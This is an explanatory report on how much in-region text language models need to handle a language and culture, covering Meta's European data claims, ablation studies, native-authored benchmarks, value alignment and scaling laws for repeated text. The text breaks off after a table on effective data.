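# How much in-region data a language model needs to handle a language and its culture

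## The claim that local data is indispensable

A large language model learns to produce text from a large amount of existing text, much of it in English. In-region data is text or speech that people in a region produce, in their language or about their life. AI companies, governments and publishers often argue that a model cannot serve a region well unless it is trained on such data. They tend to make this argument when they want something, such as access to people's posts or public money for a regional model.

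Meta made this argument to Europeans in June 2024, when it wanted to train its Llama models on their public posts on its platforms. Fratta (2024), in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, wrote for the company that without this content its models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics on social media". Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to delay the training. Meta then added to Fratta's post that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience", and that it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the moment.

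Nine months later, Meta launched the assistant in Europe after all. The chat function came in six European languages, according to ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025). A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, said the model behind it "wasn't trained on first-party data from users in the EU", meaning data from Meta's own services. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would now train on Europeans' public posts. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), it repeated its argument that its models needed varied data to pick up dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm.

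Others make similar arguments without asking for posts. Microsoft's *Unlocking data to advance European commerce and culture* (2025) reports that English makes up half of web content and Danish, Finnish, Swedish and Greek less than 0.6% each, and concludes that AI without a grasp of Europe's languages and history cannot fully serve Europeans. Chile's government presented a regional model, Latam-GPT, in February 2026. *What is Latam-GPT* (De Santos Pascual, 2026) reports that President Gabriel Boric contrasted how much information there is on the siege of Calais with how little there is on the siege of Chillán, a battle of Chilean independence.

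### Three readings of the claim

The phrase "won't accurately understand", taken literally, means that a model fails in a region without local data. One model would refute that if it had seen almost no in-region data and still handled the region's language and customs well enough for the people who live there. Researchers would have to define "well enough" beforehand and establish what the model had seen, which is hard because web crawls pick up text from almost everywhere. The European launch of Meta AI is weak evidence on this point. Meta evidently judged a model without EU users' posts fit for release, but that model could have learned Italian, and a good deal about Italy, from the open web.

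"Second-rate" is a milder word, implying that a model works without local data but works better with it. That general claim is plausible but not very informative, since almost any relevant text helps a little. A regulator or publisher needs to know which abilities a given amount of local text improves, and by how much. Measuring this requires training models on different amounts of local text and testing each ability separately. It also requires a comparison with the same amount of other text, because a model may improve simply because it has more training data.

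Meta's request depended on an even narrower claim, that the local data must include social-media posts. Fratta's sentence was broader, covering content that Europeans share "on our services and others". The right test is to replace the posts with an equal amount of local newspapers, books or web pages and check whether the model gets worse, especially at slang, sarcasm and current talk. In a notice about its training data, Meta describes a limited role for posts. It says that public and licensed data supply the breadth for "general intelligence", while content from its own products helps make models "contextually aware". The Vienna privacy group noyb, which opposed the training, replied that posts from 10% of users, given with consent, would be enough to learn Europe's languages. It offered no measurement to support that figure, but its argument distinguishes needing some posts from needing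 everyone's.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. A model might need some local text but no posts, or posts might improve one of its abilities while no local data of any kind improves another.

### How a model learns from text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers also measure training text in tokens. These counts are only roughly comparable between languages. Microsoft notes that the software that splits text into tokens often splits Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic script badly, so the same content can take more tokens in those scripts.

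Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this over the whole collection of text. Meta pretrained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, with no data from Meta's users. A year later, it pretrained Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, including public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

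Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is usually

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 1/10 adds 2.30. Certainty about the right token adds nothing, so lower is better. Loss is cheap to compute and falls smoothly as training goes on, and researchers therefore use it to study how much text a model needs. But it is an average. Most tokens in a Chilean newspaper are ordinary Spanish, and a model can predict them well while knowing nothing of Chillán.

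Continued pretraining trains a finished model further, by the same method, on new text. It is the usual way to build a regional model because it costs far less than training one from scratch. Latam-GPT is the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained further on about 297 billion tokens from 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to a copy of its documentation on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Basque research centre HiTZ adapted the same family of models with about a seventieth as much text. Its *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* lists a Basque corpus of 4.2 billion tokens. Adaptation can cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as its parameters shift towards the new text.

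Fine-tuning comes last and uses much smaller sets of examples, answers or preferences to shape how a model responds. Amounts of data that would be negligible in pretraining can be noticeable here. The open Swiss model in *Apertus* (2025) was fine-tuned on about 4.2 million examples, including 46,170 for Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, and 6,179 for Swiss-German dialects.

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when training a model on one language improves its performance in another. A model that has learned arithmetic mostly from English pages can often solve a problem in Danish once it has learned enough Danish to follow the question. Without transfer, a model would need examples of everything from algebra to cookery in each low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text compared with English. Facts can transfer too, if someone wrote them down in a language the model learned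 from. If hardly anyone has written about the siege of Chillán in any language, more general English text will not help a model learn about it.

### Region, language and kinds of text

Region and language are different things. An English-language article from Lagos about Nigerian politics is in-region data for Nigeria, even though English is the language with the most text online. A model can learn a lot of Portuguese from a Lisbon article about Portuguese politics, but that article is not in-region data for Brazil. Meta relied on the same distinction in *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024), which said that public posts would let its models reflect "British culture, history, and idiom". Its models presumably had plenty of English already, and Meta wanted the posts for what was specifically British in them.

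So a shortage of local data may be a shortage of the language, of knowledge about the place, or of both, and the remedies differ. Five kinds of text come into question:

- Native web text is what people first wrote in the language and put online. It is the default material of pretraining and varies enormously in quality.
- Translated text comes from another language, nearly always by machine. Developers can make as much of it as they can pay for, but the subject matter stays that of the original. An American news story in Greek is still about America.
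- Licensed text means books, newspapers and broadcasts that the rights holders allow a developer to use. Editors have usually gone over it, and it is rich in names, places and events. Casual speech is rarer.
- Social-media posts include, in Meta's case, anything from Instagram photo captions to Facebook comments, as Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) put it. They are short, informal and close to the day's events, and they raise questions of privacy that the other kinds mostly do not.
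- Small purpose-made sets are examples that people write or collect to fill a known gap, like the Romansh and Swiss-German ones in *Apertus*.

Native text can also be licensed, and posts are usually native text. Anyone comparing these kinds of text therefore has to specify whether they are comparing language, subject, style or the owner's permission.

### Why an ablation is stronger evidence

In an ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without one source of data. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained twelve models from scratch, four for each pairing of English with French, German or Spanish. All twelve had the same design and length of training, and the four in each pairing differed only in the treatment of documents containing two languages, which make up about 2% of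 the text.

Without those documents, the average score on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Scores on understanding and reasoning tasks changed by 4% at most, so much cross-lingual ability does not depend on seeing two languages side by side. Shao and colleagues then put back only the documents that give the same passage in both languages, and BLEU recovered to 20.2. When they put back only documents that mix languages without translating, many of them from Pinterest and forums, it reached 12.4. Little else differed between the models, so the documents probably caused the changes in translation quality. Comparing finished models could not have traced such a large effect to such a small part of the data.

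Researchers can't remove local text from a model's training without changing something else, because they must either train for less time or put other text in its place. *Double Trouble* (2026) deals with this problem in small models that learn English together with one of eight other languages. An English-only model can match a bilingual one in total training or in the amount of English, but not both. In the strictest comparison for English, both models get about 50 million tokens of English, from separate sets of documents, and only the bilingual model gets another 50 million in its second language.

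Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect of one kind of data, because the models also differ in size, design, computing budget, fine-tuning and the rest of their data. noyb argued that OpenAI and the French company Mistral have no social-media data and still outperform Meta. If so, good models do not require posts, which counts against the strongest form of Meta's claim, but posts may still have improved Meta's own models. Comparing Llama 3, which had no user data, with Llama 4, which had posts, has the same problem, because Meta also changed how the model handles images and text together and how it set the training parameters.

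Comparing languages has a similar weakness. For low-resource European languages, Microsoft plotted scores on a school mathematics test against each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The share accounted for about 82% of the variation. Yet languages with more web text may also have better tokenization or better translations of the test, and a mathematics test has little to do with culture.

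Latam-GPT is an intermediate case because its starting point, Llama 3.1, is public. Araujo (2026), in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, compared the two models on questions about Latin American food, wildlife, geography and traditions. Latam-GPT answered 39.5% correctly and Llama 3.1 37.6%. On a test of reasoning in Spanish, Latam-GPT scored 45.8 and Llama 3.1 scored 61.5. Araujo interprets the results as a real gain in local knowledge that came with a loss of general ability. That may be right, but Latam-GPT's fine-tuning also differs from Llama 3.1's, and this could have caused part of the gain or the loss. A proper control would be a second copy of Llama 3.1 trained on 297 billion tokens of general text and given the same fine-tuning. Two newer and smaller models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, answered only 31.3% and 27.1% of the local questions correctly. Araujo concludes that the facts were never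 in their training data, but their size could also explain the low scores, since smaller models generally retain fewer facts.

Ablations also have a weakness, which is their small scale. The models of Shao and colleagues had 1.35 billion parameters and those in *Double Trouble* had 310 million, far fewer than the 70 billion of Latam-GPT. A larger model may need less local text for the same result, or make better use of it. Repeating a full training run without one source takes a lot of compute: Llama 4 Maverick took 2.38 million processor hours, according to Stanford CRFM. According to the same report, Meta does not disclose how Llama 4's training data divides by language or type of source, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the posts. Meta could test how much the posts matter with modest compute by continuing the pretraining of a small model twice, once with European posts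 and once with the same number of tokens from European newspapers.

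## How competence is measured, and how current models score

A model needs several abilities to serve a region well, and it can have some without the others. Local text might be essential for one ability and nearly useless for another, so researchers need to test them separately. The table divides competence into five layers and gives an example question for each that a tester could ask a model in Danish.

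| Layer | Sample question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and fluency | Which is correct for "Yesterday I bought a book": "I går jeg købte en bog" or "I går købte jeg en bog"? | The second, because the verb comes second in a Danish main clause |
| Comprehension and reasoning | A train leaves Aarhus at 9:40 and the journey takes 3 hours and 10 minutes. When does it arrive? | 12:50 |
| Local knowledge | Which bird do many Danes eat on the evening of 10 November? | Duck, for St Martin's Eve |
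| Informal speech, dialect and slang | What do people from Jutland mean when they call something "træls"? | That it is annoying |
| Norms and values | What would ten people picked at random say about abortion? | A spread of opinions close to that in Danish surveys |

A model needs to know little about Denmark to answer the first two questions, and it can learn the arithmetic through cross-lingual transfer. To answer the question about the duck, it must have learned from a text that mentions the custom. The question about abortion has no single correct answer, so a model does well on it if the answers of its ten imagined people split in about the same proportions as those of real Danes.

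### What translated tests miss

Developers often test models in languages other than English with translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions on academic subjects. Translation is cheap and gives every language the same questions. If a model scores lower in Yoruba than in English, it probably has trouble with Yoruba.

Translated questions keep their original subject matter. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that the translations keep the original's Western slant. A model can answer a Danish translation of a question about American constitutional law without knowing anything about Denmark. A high score is therefore good evidence of comprehension and reasoning but almost no evidence of local knowledge, and treating it as a measure of how well a model serves Danes overstates the model's cultural competence.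 Training on translated text can inflate the score further, because it tends to help on translated tests in particular.

*Global MMLU* labels questions as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic, so testers can report scores for the two groups separately. Models rank differently on the two, which suggests that cultural knowledge does not simply come with general ability. But even the culturally sensitive questions come from the original English MMLU, so a good score on them in Yoruba mostly shows that a model knows about the West and can use that knowledge in Yoruba.

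### Tests that start from local material

Native-authored benchmarks avoid this problem by taking their questions from the region. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected exam questions in 44 languages, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Native speakers and regional associations helped gather its material from school and university exams, professional certification exams, and licence tests such as driving tests. About 78% of the material was previously unpublished, which lowers the risk that models had seen the answers in training. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%.

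Romanou and colleagues sort the questions into four types:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, like a question about a physical law.
- Region-conditional questions have an answer that depends on the country, such as the speed limit or the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions concern one region, but reference works around the world document the answer. Major historical events belong here.
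- Region-embedded questions concern facts that appear mainly in local sources, such as a folk practice, a local dish or a minor historical figure.

The last type is the most relevant to whether a model needs in-region data, because a model is unlikely to learn such facts from English text. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and human annotators who labelled a sample agreed with it only 76% of the time. The label "region-embedded" is also based on a judgement about what English reference works contain, not on a search of them.

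Exams cover what education ministries and licensing offices consider important, which leaves out much of ordinary life. *BLEnD* (2024) tests everyday knowledge in 13 languages and 16 countries or regions, on the grounds that sources like Wikipedia often do not record it. The benchmark includes both South and North Korea, so it can detect a model that knows Korean but assumes every Korean speaker is South Korean.

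Other benchmarks cover fewer languages but more layers. *SEA-HELM* (2025) is a suite of tests for Southeast Asia that began with Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Filipino. An updated version, described in AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), adds Malay and Burmese. Linguists and native speakers wrote the grammar items, and a new variant requires the model to write sentences that follow a given rule. For norms, Filipinos helped write situations that people in the Philippines might plausibly encounter. The model used to choose the most fitting response from a list, but now it has to write its own, which another model grades. *SEA-HELM* adjusts its scores for random guessing, so a score near zero means a model does about as well as chance.

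*NorEval* (2025) consists of 24 datasets that people made for Norwegian, covering both official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. It also measures how well humans do on the tests. This is especially useful for judging how well a model understands the language, because a score of 80% is close to human level if Norwegians score 82%, but well below it if they score 99%.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, which models must answer briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Native speakers wrote the questions from local encyclopedias, dictionaries, official documents, media and forums. In an audit, Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. The benchmark is partly hard by design, because they encouraged the writers to try questions on commercial models first and flagged many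 of the easy ones for revision or replacement. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that a model fails half of the cultural questions people ordinarily ask.

These benchmarks cover informal speech least. Exam papers contain little slang, and Nynorsk is a written standard rather than a dialect. *MSQA* has 220 questions on expression and communication, but its use of dictionaries favours established idioms over recent slang. This gap makes it much harder to test Meta's argument about posts.

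### Scores of the leading models

On translated tests, the best models score nearly the same across languages. *Multilingual support*, a page by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports Global MMLU results as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish, 99.4% in Hindi, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches 98.1% in Spanish, 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. So a shortage of text in a language still lowers a small model's score noticeably when it barely affects a large model's.

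Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 answered 94.0% of Global MMLU correctly on average over 42 languages. It also scored 93.0% on MILU, a test in ten Indian languages and English that includes culturally grounded knowledge. MILU is more relevant to local competence than Global MMLU, which is translated, although an average that includes English could hide a weak language.

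A model can do well on an academic test in a language with little text online, as Claude Fable 5.2's result in Yoruba shows, though its local knowledge could still be weak. People often infer a model's quality in a language from the amount of text online. In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, by the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. Languages of poorer countries have few addresses, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them, and Mahler concludes that AI models often lack the accuracy and nuance to be useful in such places. His analysis measures the supply of text but gives no model scores by language.

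The table shows the percentage of *INCLUDE-2.0* questions that selected models answered correctly in the original language, averaged over languages. The three commercial models at the top are older than the newest commercial models of late 2026, which may do better.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
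| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, open) | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss, open) | 41.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |

Every model does worse on facts from local sources than on regional facts documented worldwide. The difference averages 14.5 points for the four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested. That probably overstates the effect of missing local text, because famous facts are also easier. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores only about 6 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-agnostic ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 10 points lower. Neither comparison isolates the effect of region, since a mathematics question and a question about a folk instrument differ in more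 than their region. Even the best model in the table gets a quarter of the region-embedded questions wrong.

Romanou and colleagues also asked every question in English translation, to separate weak language skills from missing knowledge. A model that knows a fact but reads the original language badly should do better in English, and most open models did. Apertus 70B, for instance, answered 55.5% of the region-anchored questions correctly in English and 45.1% in the original language. For most of the open models, the drop from English to the original language was somewhat larger on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, but by at most 5.8 points, so their main problem was the language itself.

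The commercial models showed the opposite pattern on region-embedded questions. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 72.5% in the original language and 63.4% in English. One explanation is that these models learned the facts from native text and recall them more easily in the same language. Another is that the translations, which GPT-5.5 made and nobody fully checked, garbled some of the questions. Region-agnostic questions provide a rough check, since a law of physics should be no easier to recall in Thai than in English. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.7 points higher in the original language on these questions, which suggests that translation did some damage. Subtracting this from its 9.1-point advantage on region-embedded questions leaves 6.4 points. The same calculation leaves between 5 and 8 points for each of the commercial models. The true effect of language could be smaller, because translation may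 well distort the names of local dishes more than it distorts physics.

Models seem to lack some regional facts altogether. Romanou and colleagues call a regional question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group do no better than chance on it in either language. About 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions are knowledge-dark. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria have the highest shares. The group includes many small models, so a leading model may be able to answer some of these questions. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can serve one country much worse than another for lack of text about it, even where English is an official language, as it is in both Ghana and Nigeria.

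An average for a language can hide differences between the countries where it is spoken. Asking in Spanish rather than English helps more than usual with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than usual with questions about Panama and Uruguay. An overall ranking can likewise hide differences between languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average but came first in only 55 of the 91 languages, although just eight of its losses were statistically significant.

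*MSQA*, with its open answers, produces lower scores and larger differences. Its main score combines two figures:

F = 2 × C × A / (C + A),

where C is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly and A is the percentage correct among those it tried to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7, GPT-5.5 55.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 50.8. Gemini's lead deserves some caution because the same model marked everyone's answers, although it only had to compare them with a given solution. By language, Gemini ranged from 79.7 in French to 52.8 in Japanese. Such figures do not rank a model's languages reliably, since the Japanese questions were harder and the Thai and Portuguese ones easier.

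How a test treats unanswered questions can affect how much a model appears to know. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a collapse in cultural coverage. However, it did not commit to an answer on 38.8% of all questions, far more than any other model, and it was right on 64.5% of those it did answer, compared with 56.1% for GPT-5.5. Caution may therefore explain some of its apparent lack of knowledge.

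GPT-5.5 scored highest on questions about expression and communication (60.7) and lowest on history (52.5), so established idioms are evidently not its weakest point. But across all 21 models, 19% of wrong answers involved a misunderstood local term or idiom.

Thinking longer or searching the web does not reliably make up for missing knowledge. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture, found that extended reasoning often failed to fill the gaps. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same web search tool. GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve. The search sometimes missed the local source, and the models sometimes failed to use what it found. The experiment used only one search tool and a few older models, so better search might still replace some local training data. Users also could not rely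 on the models' stated confidence, because most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

### Regional models on the same tests

Governments and companies have reasons for building regional models that no benchmark measures. One is the worry that a foreign supplier could cut a country off, which Gordon (2026) describes in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI makes a model for Cantonese, told Gordon that training it cost around $250,000 and that governments do not need the most powerful models. These reasons do not show whether such a model also knows its region better.

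The leading general models score well above the smaller multilingual and regional ones on native-authored tests. On region-embedded questions in *INCLUDE-2.0*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored more than twice as high as Apertus 70B, a model built to cover a very wide range of languages. Apertus also trails on region-agnostic questions, so its lower score reflects weaker general ability as much as weaker local knowledge.

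Among models of the same size, a local focus seems to help. Chen and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters on the French part of *MSQA*. CroissantLLM, built with a focus on French, scored 13.10%, or about 11 of the 84 questions, and the general model Qwen3 scored 3.57%, or about 3. The two models also differ in their design and training, and Chen and colleagues call such comparisons trend evidence rather than a controlled experiment. A version of ByteDance's Doubao shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. It scored 55.7 on the Chinese questions and GPT-5.5 scored 44.5, although GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher overall. Several of the people who built the benchmark work at ByteDance, and reviewers used an earlier Doubao model to help judge how hard the questions were.

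SEA-LION v4.8 provides the closest comparison, because it starts from a known general model. AI Singapore, which develops this family of models for Southeast Asia, took two sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and continued their pretraining on text for the region, mixed with mathematics and code. It then fine-tuned them. These are the *SEA-HELM* scores of the 120-billion-parameter model before and after:

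| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Average | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The gains were largest in the languages where the general model was weakest. Overall scores rose from near chance in Burmese but only a little in Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well. On the cultural tests, scores rose from 0 to 37.68 in Burmese and from 48.82 to 67.85 in Indonesian. So a model can be good at a language overall and still have much to gain in cultural competence.

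It is harder to tell how much of this came from local text. Much of the regional training data was instructions with answers and sentences paired with English translations, rather than ordinary web pages. During fine-tuning, a much larger Nemotron model also corrected SEA-LION's outputs token by token, which could have raised SEA-LION's scores in any language. The Filipino score rose by 4 points although the continued pretraining had no dedicated Filipino text. AI Singapore attributes such gains to transfer from other languages and general improvement, but its fine-tuning data included Filipino.

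More regional training does not guarantee a larger gain. The smaller SEA-LION, with 30 billion parameters, went through 150 billion tokens of continued pretraining, against 33.5 billion for the larger model, yet its average rose by only about 5 points, from 46.89 to 51.57. A newer general model can also outscore a regional one on tests of the region's cultures. The smaller SEA-LION scored 48.98 in Thai and 50.31 in Vietnamese on the cultural tests, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a newer general model of the same size, scored 65.56 and 62.76 without AI Singapore's adaptation.

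None of these comparisons is between a model trained on local data and one trained without it. Anthropic describes its training data only in broad terms, as a mix of public web content, datasets that may be public or private, and text that other models produced, so outsiders can't tell from this how much Yoruba or Danish text its models were trained on. A general model's lead over a Danish one on knowledge of Denmark may come from its larger size, more Danish training text, or both. That lead is good evidence that a country can get a competent model without building one, but it is not evidence that a model can become competent without the country's text.

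### Better language skills and closer values

Factual tests do not show whose opinions a model reproduces. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) examined whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. It compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

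They took their reference values from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which poll representative samples on topics such as family, religion and the environment. For each topic, they calculated the share of a population in favour. They then asked a model, in one of the four languages, to imagine a survey of random people and write down the replies. The prompt named no country, so the language was the only hint about where these people lived. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each of the tested model's replies as for or against, and they used these labels to calculate the share in favour.

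Rystrøm and colleagues measured cultural alignment as the rank correlation between the two sets of shares. It is 1 if the model and the population rank the topics in the same order of popularity, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The highest values were only around 0.4. They then used a regression to estimate how alignment changes with a model's score on language benchmarks, controlling for how consistently the model answers when asked again.

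For Gemma, better language skills were associated with values closer to the population's in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. The association was close to zero in Danish, positive but not statistically significant in Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. Consistency was a much stronger predictor than language skill. Better multilingual ability therefore sometimes accompanies closer values, but does not by itself produce them.

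Rystrøm and colleagues suggest a threshold below which models may improve because they begin to understand the task and learn more about the culture, and above which other influences, such as fine-tuning, matter more. That is plausible, but each trend rests on only three models from one company, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. The measure also does not separate countries well. The surveyed countries mostly agree on which opinions are popular, with correlations between them of 0.7 to 0.95 in most cases, so a model can resemble Denmark and the United States at once. Nor does a model have to share a population's opinions to serve it well. For example, someone in Copenhagen who asks for help with a letter to the council may never notice what the model assumes about Danish views on religion.

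The study also offers evidence on where a model's values come from. If they come from native text in pretraining, a prompt in Danish or Dutch should bring out Danish or Dutch values, whereas answers should lean towards American values if they come from fine-tuning, which is mostly in English. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese. The amount of native text does not explain this pattern well, since there is more Dutch than Danish online but the American lean was more common in Dutch.

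## How performance grows with the amount of native text

Researchers measure how much a given amount of native text contributes to a model's performance by training many models on known amounts of it. They usually summarise the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text.

### What doubling the text does

The most common scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022:

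L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on unseen text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from limited text. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the losses of many trained models.

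Adding text changes only the data term, which is multiplied by 2^−β each time D doubles. In one estimate for English, β is 0.41. At that value, doubling the text cuts the data term by 25%, and halving the text raises it by 33%. Cutting the term in half takes 2^(1/0.41), or about 5.4, times as much text.

Returns diminish quickly as the corpus grows. With the same β, adding a billion tokens to a corpus of one billion lowers the loss about 400 times as much as adding them to a corpus of 100 billion. A collection of newspapers could therefore lower the loss noticeably in Burmese and hardly at all in French. A French collection might still teach a model facts that appear nowhere else, though these would barely change the average loss.

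### The ATLAS experiments

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) was at the time the largest study of scaling laws across languages, with 774 training runs on models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text came from MADLAD-400, a collection based on Common Crawl that covers more than 400 languages. Some models learned one language, some two, and some as many as 420. The team measured loss in 48 languages, in a form that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

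Models trained on a single language show the effect of native text most directly. Longpre and colleagues trained such models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and published fitted scaling laws for the first six. When they plotted how loss falls as training grows, the six curves ran nearly parallel. More text and larger models therefore bring similar improvements even in languages with different grammar and scripts, such as Russian and Chinese. Developers can expect roughly the same returns in other languages as in English, as long as they have fresh text.

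Hindi and Swahili run out of fresh text early. Once the models have gone through the same text many times, the loss falls more slowly and the loss curves for these languages bend upward. MADLAD-400 has only 770 million tokens of Swahili. Models with 2 billion parameters processed about 4.2 million tokens in each training step, so they got through all the Swahili in fewer than 200 steps. Training lasted at least 30,000 steps, or more than 160 passes over the same text.

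The table shows how much unique text MADLAD-400 has in each language and the fitted β. The last two columns follow from β.

| Language | Unique tokens | β | Data term if the text doubles | Data term if the text halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | −25% | +33% |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | −35% | +55% |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | −36% | +56% |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | −27% | +38% |
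| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | −24% | +31% |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.26 | −16% | +20% |

These exponents differ more than I would expect for nearly parallel curves, probably because a larger E combined with a larger β gives almost the same curve over the range the experiments covered. When Longpre and colleagues switched to a tokenizer built for many languages, β rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for English and fell from 0.64 to 0.45 for French, although the models still learned from the same text. So the table is not good evidence that French gains more from extra text than English does.

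The Swahili fit is the least reliable. It puts E at zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough text could predict Swahili perfectly. Longpre and colleagues also say they could take few or no measurements in languages like Swahili before the text began to repeat.

### What repeated text is worth

To account for repetition, *ATLAS* replaces D in the scaling law with effective data, the amount of fresh native text that would help as much as the mixture the model actually received:

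D_eff = S(D_t; U_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i; U_i) + τ_other S(D_other; U_other)

The first part counts text in the target language, t. The other parts add text in other languages, and the weights τ measure how much a token in each language helps with the target language. These weights vary widely between pairs of languages. For a model trained on only one language, only the first part applies.

The function S discounts repeated text:

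S(D; U) = D, if D ≤ U

S(D; U) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D > U

U is the number of unique tokens and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats, so D/U is the number of passes, or epochs, over the text. The first pass counts in full, and every later pass counts for less than the one before. The constant λ sets how fast the value of each pass declines. As the passes continue, the exponential shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of U(1 + 1/λ).

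Longpre and colleagues fitted λ but did not publish its value. Muennighoff and colleagues used an equivalent formula in an older paper, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), and estimated the constant that corresponds to 1/λ at about 16, which would make λ about 0.06.

Suppose a language has 1 billion unique tokens and a model trains on them ten times. With λ = 1/16, the exponent is −9/16 and e^(−9/16) is about 0.57. S is then 1 billion × [1 + 16 × 0.43], or about 7.9 billion, so the 10 billion tokens processed help as much as 7.9 billion fresh ones would. S cannot exceed 17 billion, however many passes the model makes. The next table shows S for other numbers of passes, and for λ = 1/5 in case repeated text loses its value faster.

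| Passes over 1 billion unique tokens | Effective data, λ = 1/16 | Effective data, λ = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | 2.0 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 4 | 3.7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 10 | 7.9 billion | 5.2 billion |
| 40 | 15.6 billion | 6.0 billion |
| Unlimited | 17 billion | 6 billion |

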